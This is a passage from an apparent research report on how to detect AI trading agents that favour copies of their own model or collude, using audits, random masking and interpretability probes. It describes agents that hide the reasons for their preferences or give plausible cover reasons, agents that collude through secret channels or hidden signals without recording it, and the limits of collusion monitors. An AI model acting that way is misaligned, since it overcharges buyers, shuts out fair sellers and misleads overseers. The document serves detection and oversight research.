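Longer games would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.5, even a 100-round game is worth fewer than two independent decisions.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, so the researcher should measure it in a pilot study. Correlations in related measurements vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when a model judged the same item repeatedly. At those correlations, ten judgements give less information than two independent ones. Rounds of a game may be more or less alike than repeated answers to one question.

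Many existing studies could probably have detected only large effects. Long and Teplica ran 100 games per condition in their two-player studies. If each choice had been a yes or no and the correlation had been 0.5, 100 games could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more.

One-round games require much less computation, because 1,600 of them replace the 16,800 rounds. They can't show how cooperation develops, but they can test whether a label changes an agent's first reaction. The runs must differ in some relevant way. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, as Gemini did when it opened at 3.00 in all of Lee's markets, running that prompt 1,600 times provides no more information than running it once. Using a different message in each run helps to avoid this.

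### Many comparisons and several wordings

The 24 conditions form 276 pairs. If labels had no effect and the researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, about 14 would appear significant by chance. The researcher should therefore choose a few comparisons and publish the choice before running the experiment. These might include the agent's stated own model against a different model, any label against none, and unlabelled messages from the agent's true model against unlabelled messages from another model. A fourth comparison could test whether the effect of a matching label depends on who wrote the message.

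*evalci* applies Holm's method to all the comparisons together, which sets a stricter standard. With four comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. The researcher needs about 2,220 independent decisions on each side of a comparison, instead of 1,560, to have an 80% chance of meeting the strictest threshold.

Pooling conditions reduces the number of decisions needed. Four of the 24 conditions have a label that matches the model named in the agent's prompt, and four have a label with the other model's name. Comparing these two pooled sets requires only 555 decisions per condition, or about 13,300 for the whole experiment. The comparison gives the average effect of a matching label, but it can't reliably show whether the effect is present in every condition.

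The wording of the prompt also needs care, because small changes can alter the results. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, replacing "group" with "team" raised favouritism to the maximum of 10 points in two models when giving was free. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" reduced the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter. A researcher who used only one wording might mistake its effect for a general effect of labels.

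Running more games can't make up for testing too few prompt wordings. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that results from prompts that share a template are correlated, so each family of prompts counts as a cluster. Suppose a label's effect averages 5 points and varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4. With five wordings, the standard error of the average is at least 4/√5 = 1.8 points, however many games the researcher runs, and the effect is barely distinguishable from chance. With 20 wordings, the standard error can fall to 0.9.

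Finding no significant difference doesn't show that agents treat everyone equally, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. To support a claim of equal treatment, Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* uses an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than 1 point in either direction.

### Testing live systems

A laboratory agent may behave differently from the bakery's buying agent, which has its own instructions, software and order history. The bakery can test its agent by replaying old tenders in a separate copy of the system and swapping the mills' model names. Every bid keeps its price, quality and position, so if the agent picks a different mill, either the model name or chance caused the change. Repeating each tender several times shows how much is due to chance.

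Researchers test for hiring discrimination by sending employers matching CVs under different names, but they can't send one employer the same CV twice without revealing the test. *Prestige over merit* (2025) adapted this method to audit GPT-4o mini as a reviewer of scientific manuscripts. Because the model retained nothing between sessions, the researchers could submit an identical manuscript repeatedly under new names and institutions.

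Discrimination is harder for an outsider to detect, because a live buying agent with a record of past bids might notice duplicates, just as an employer would. A mill that suspects discrimination could vary its own label at random across tenders while calculating its bids in the same way. It would need many tenders, and its labels would have to be honest, so it might give its model's name in some tenders and leave it out in others.

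A marketplace can test many buyers at once by *random masking*. For each tender, it tosses a coin to decide whether to hide the bidders' model names. If Qwen buyers choose Qwen sellers more often when the names are visible, the names must be affecting their choices. The marketplace should hide every name in a tender or none, because a single missing name could look suspicious.

*Source Preference in the Wild* reports such a test with agents that searched for products, hotels and papers. Showing the sources instead of hiding them widened the gap between preferred and avoided websites by about 12 percentage points on average. In nine of eleven models, restoring the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change. A marketplace that removed the model's name from a mill's description but left "qwen-sales-2" in the message header might therefore do very little to hide which model the mill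 uses.

Masking by tender can also underestimate the effect on prices. If the mills' agents learn from visible tenders that they are copies, they may keep prices high in masked tenders too. To measure this, the marketplace would have to mask whole regions or groups of firms that rarely trade with each other.

A third opportunity arises when a firm changes its model. Suppose the second mill used to win 40% of tenders, both from buyers on Qwen and from other buyers. After it switches from GPT to Qwen, it wins 52% from buyers on Qwen and 45% from the others. The 5-point rise among other buyers suggests that the new model writes better bids or offers better terms. The additional 7 points among Qwen buyers might be favouritism.

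Comparing the two groups of buyers is essential because a new model may bargain very differently. Liang and Xu found that a model's provider predicted who gained from a negotiation better than the model's capability did. Even with this comparison, a change could occur because Qwen buyers particularly like the way Qwen writes. If the mill keeps its agent's old name for the first month after the switch, any change in that month can't come from the name. The result would be convincing only if several mills switched at different times, since something else might have changed in one mill's dealings with Qwen buyers.

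### The records and who holds them

All of these tests depend on records that are usually spread among several companies.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| All bids, including losing ones, and their order | Whether the offers were equal | The buyer or marketplace |
| Everything the agent read, including names and headers | Which labels it could see | The company operating the agent |
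| Model versions and the dates of changes | Which agents were copies | The operator and the model's developer |
| Instructions and goals | Whether somebody asked for the behaviour | The operator |
| Costs and spare capacity | Whether matching prices have an ordinary cause | Each seller |
| Delivery times and quality | Whether the chosen seller was better | The buyer |

Operators need to save the full text the agent read at the time, because a later reconstruction may leave out a header or an agent name.

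An investigator can partly make up for missing information about which models agents use by examining their behaviour. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a classifier that used a few turns of ordinary conversation to identify which of six models an agent ran on, with 98% accuracy. A second tool judged whether two sets of conversations came from the same agent, which could reveal that a mill or its supplier had silently changed the model or its instructions. *AgentTrace* (2026) looks for signs of the model in how an agent uses tools, which is more useful when agents exchange orders and forms rather than prose. But the six models in the conversation test were mostly small, and the classifier can only identify models it was trained on.

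### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence

Remarks about copies in an agent's reasoning are worth investigating, but an agent can discriminate without making any. The coding agents that Betley and colleagues tested never mentioned the labels that affected their choices. An agent can also present a preference as an ordinary judgement. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, when a listing gave no price, some agents said they chose an item from a preferred website because the site was usually cheap, which a reader of the log would take for a sensible concern for the user's budget.

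Asking the model directly isn't reliable either. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models' stated preferences between news outlets, journals and shops with their choices when identical content appeared under different names. The degree of agreement varied widely. For instance, GPT-4.1 Mini favoured news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to larger followings when choosing between articles.

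Suspicious messages alone don't prove that agents colluded. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had agents work together on tasks such as allocating software jobs, and gave some of them a secret channel. Agents sometimes planned to collude in their messages but then chose harmless actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An investigator therefore needs records of both what agents write and what they do.

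### Looking for collusion inside the model

Researchers have also begun to look for collusion in models' internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take this activity as input, on committee discussions in which some agents had secret instructions to collude. They then tested the probes on a blackjack game in which colluding agents passed hidden signals. The best method for each of four models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. Claude Sonnet, which read only the transcripts, identified 11 of 20 colluding runs even after seeing examples of the probes' training data.

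Colluding agents may write nothing about their collusion. In one environment, where nobody had told the agents to collude, they mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Rose and colleagues found that their probes worked only partly in such cases.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) describes a method that detects collusion without labelled examples by comparing the internal representations of pairs of agents. In 99% of the runs where it detected collusion, the method separated the colluding pair from the rest of the group, but it couldn't tell which side was colluding.

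These scores overstate how well the probes detect collusion, because a probe may detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same secret instruction but refused to follow it. A probe built using Rose and colleagues' method couldn't distinguish these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 after they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

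One probe was trained on agents that all had the same instruction and were free to accept or refuse. It scored 0.73 without the instruction, so the models' internal activity contains some trace of the decision. With the instruction in place, the strongest version of this type of probe caught 45% of collusion attempts when 1% of honest groups set off a false alarm. If 50 out of 10,000 groups colluded, the probe would catch about 22 of them and falsely flag about 100 honest groups, so fewer than one in five alarms would be correct.

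A probe that mainly detects instructions to collude would miss copies that quietly keep prices high without such instructions. A probe for discrimination would need a control group of agents that know their partner is a copy but treat it like any other agent. Otherwise, the probe might detect only that an agent had read that its partner was a copy. These methods require access to the model's internal activity, which most mills and most users of closed models don't have.

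Nakamura and colleagues measure the damage by how far the group's result falls short of the result the same agents reach under normal conditions. Even a working probe wouldn't measure that damage. The comparison can reveal harmful coordination whether or not anyone knows why it happened.

### When different treatment becomes harm

An agent can treat its copies differently without harming anyone. A bakery may even pay less if its agent bargains harder with copies of itself. To show harm, an investigator has to compare the actual outcome with the outcome when the agents' identities are hidden from each other.

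The harm to the bakery is overpayment. Buecheler and colleagues measured the influence of sales messages by raising the price of the product with the message until agents chose it only half of the time. They call this price increase the message's *price-equivalent*. The same method would also work for a label that identifies a seller as a copy.

A label's price-equivalent is more informative than the share of equal-price bids it wins. Six of the messages won at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $10,000 order of flour, a seller using the weakest of the six could charge about $160 extra before losing half of its sales, while a seller using the strongest could charge about $2,140 extra.

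The losing mill misses a whole order that it should have won, even though the bakery might lose very little by choosing the worse offer. Agents make some bad choices without any bias, so a test for discrimination needs a baseline error rate. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, when agents with no preference between the sources chose only one of two items, they picked the one that met fewer requirements 19% of the time. Suppose the second mill makes the better offer in 500 tenders. If it loses 95 of them when labels are hidden and 150 when they are visible, it lost 55 more contracts because of the labels.

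People who buy bread care whether flour costs more than it otherwise would. To find out, the investigator would need to know the mills' costs, or to find that prices fall when labels are hidden across a whole market. If hiding labels makes no difference but prices are still above the competitive level, customers are paying too much for some other reason.

### Hiding identities from agents

Del Giudice and colleagues found that agents split along visible labels, even when the labels were false. As a simple remedy, they propose showing agents only the information about each other that they need for the task, such as their capabilities. The *orchestrator*, the software that manages the group, would keep a private record of each agent's provider, so that its operator could still trace errors, assign work and hold someone responsible.

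Keeping this record is fairly easy inside one company. The bakery and the mills have no common orchestrator, so a marketplace or another third party would have to keep it, and could abuse it. If Alibaba ran the marketplace, for example, it would know which sellers used Qwen, while the other bidders would not.

But accountability doesn't usually require the buying agent to know the other agent's model. The bakery needs to know which mill made an offer, whether the mill's agent had authority to make it and whom to sue if the flour never arrives. A verified company name can provide this information without revealing that the agent runs on Qwen. An investigator could get the model's name later from the private record.

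Hiding the company as well would have bigger drawbacks. If a mill gets a new pseudonym for every tender, the buyer can't reward it for years of reliable deliveries, and a dishonest mill can escape its bad record. A permanent pseudonym preserves the record but gives agents more chances to work out which model is behind it. The marketplace could instead show a verified summary of each mill's record, such as the share of orders that arrived on time, without a name that links one tender to the next.

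There are also legitimate reasons to know which model another agent runs on. The bakery's security team may need to block agents on a version with a known flaw. A buyer might want its suppliers to use different models so that they don't all make the same mistake. The people responsible for these decisions could see the record even if the agent choosing between bids can't.

Khan and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore visible labels largely failed to remove source preferences. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, telling agents that a website had no relation to a product's price made almost no difference. Adding the missing price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Buyers could therefore require complete bids, so that their agents have less reason to guess from a name.

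Hiding labels also doesn't stop an agent from recognising a copy's style. White and colleagues' classifier needed only a few turns of conversation, and some of the stronger models that Mitropolsky and colleagues tested could recognise copies by questioning them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models are more certain about what follows their own text than what follows other models' text, even when all the models play the same character. This difference doesn't have to affect an agent's decisions. In Del Giudice and colleagues' experiments, the agents' styles differed measurably, but groups without labels didn't split.

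For simple purchases, a marketplace can remove most of the style by replacing messages with a form for price, quantity, quality and delivery date. Complicated negotiations need more room for explanation. Having another model rewrite every message might help, but White and colleagues' second tool could still link conversations from the same agent after rewriting. A rewritten offer might also lose an important condition.
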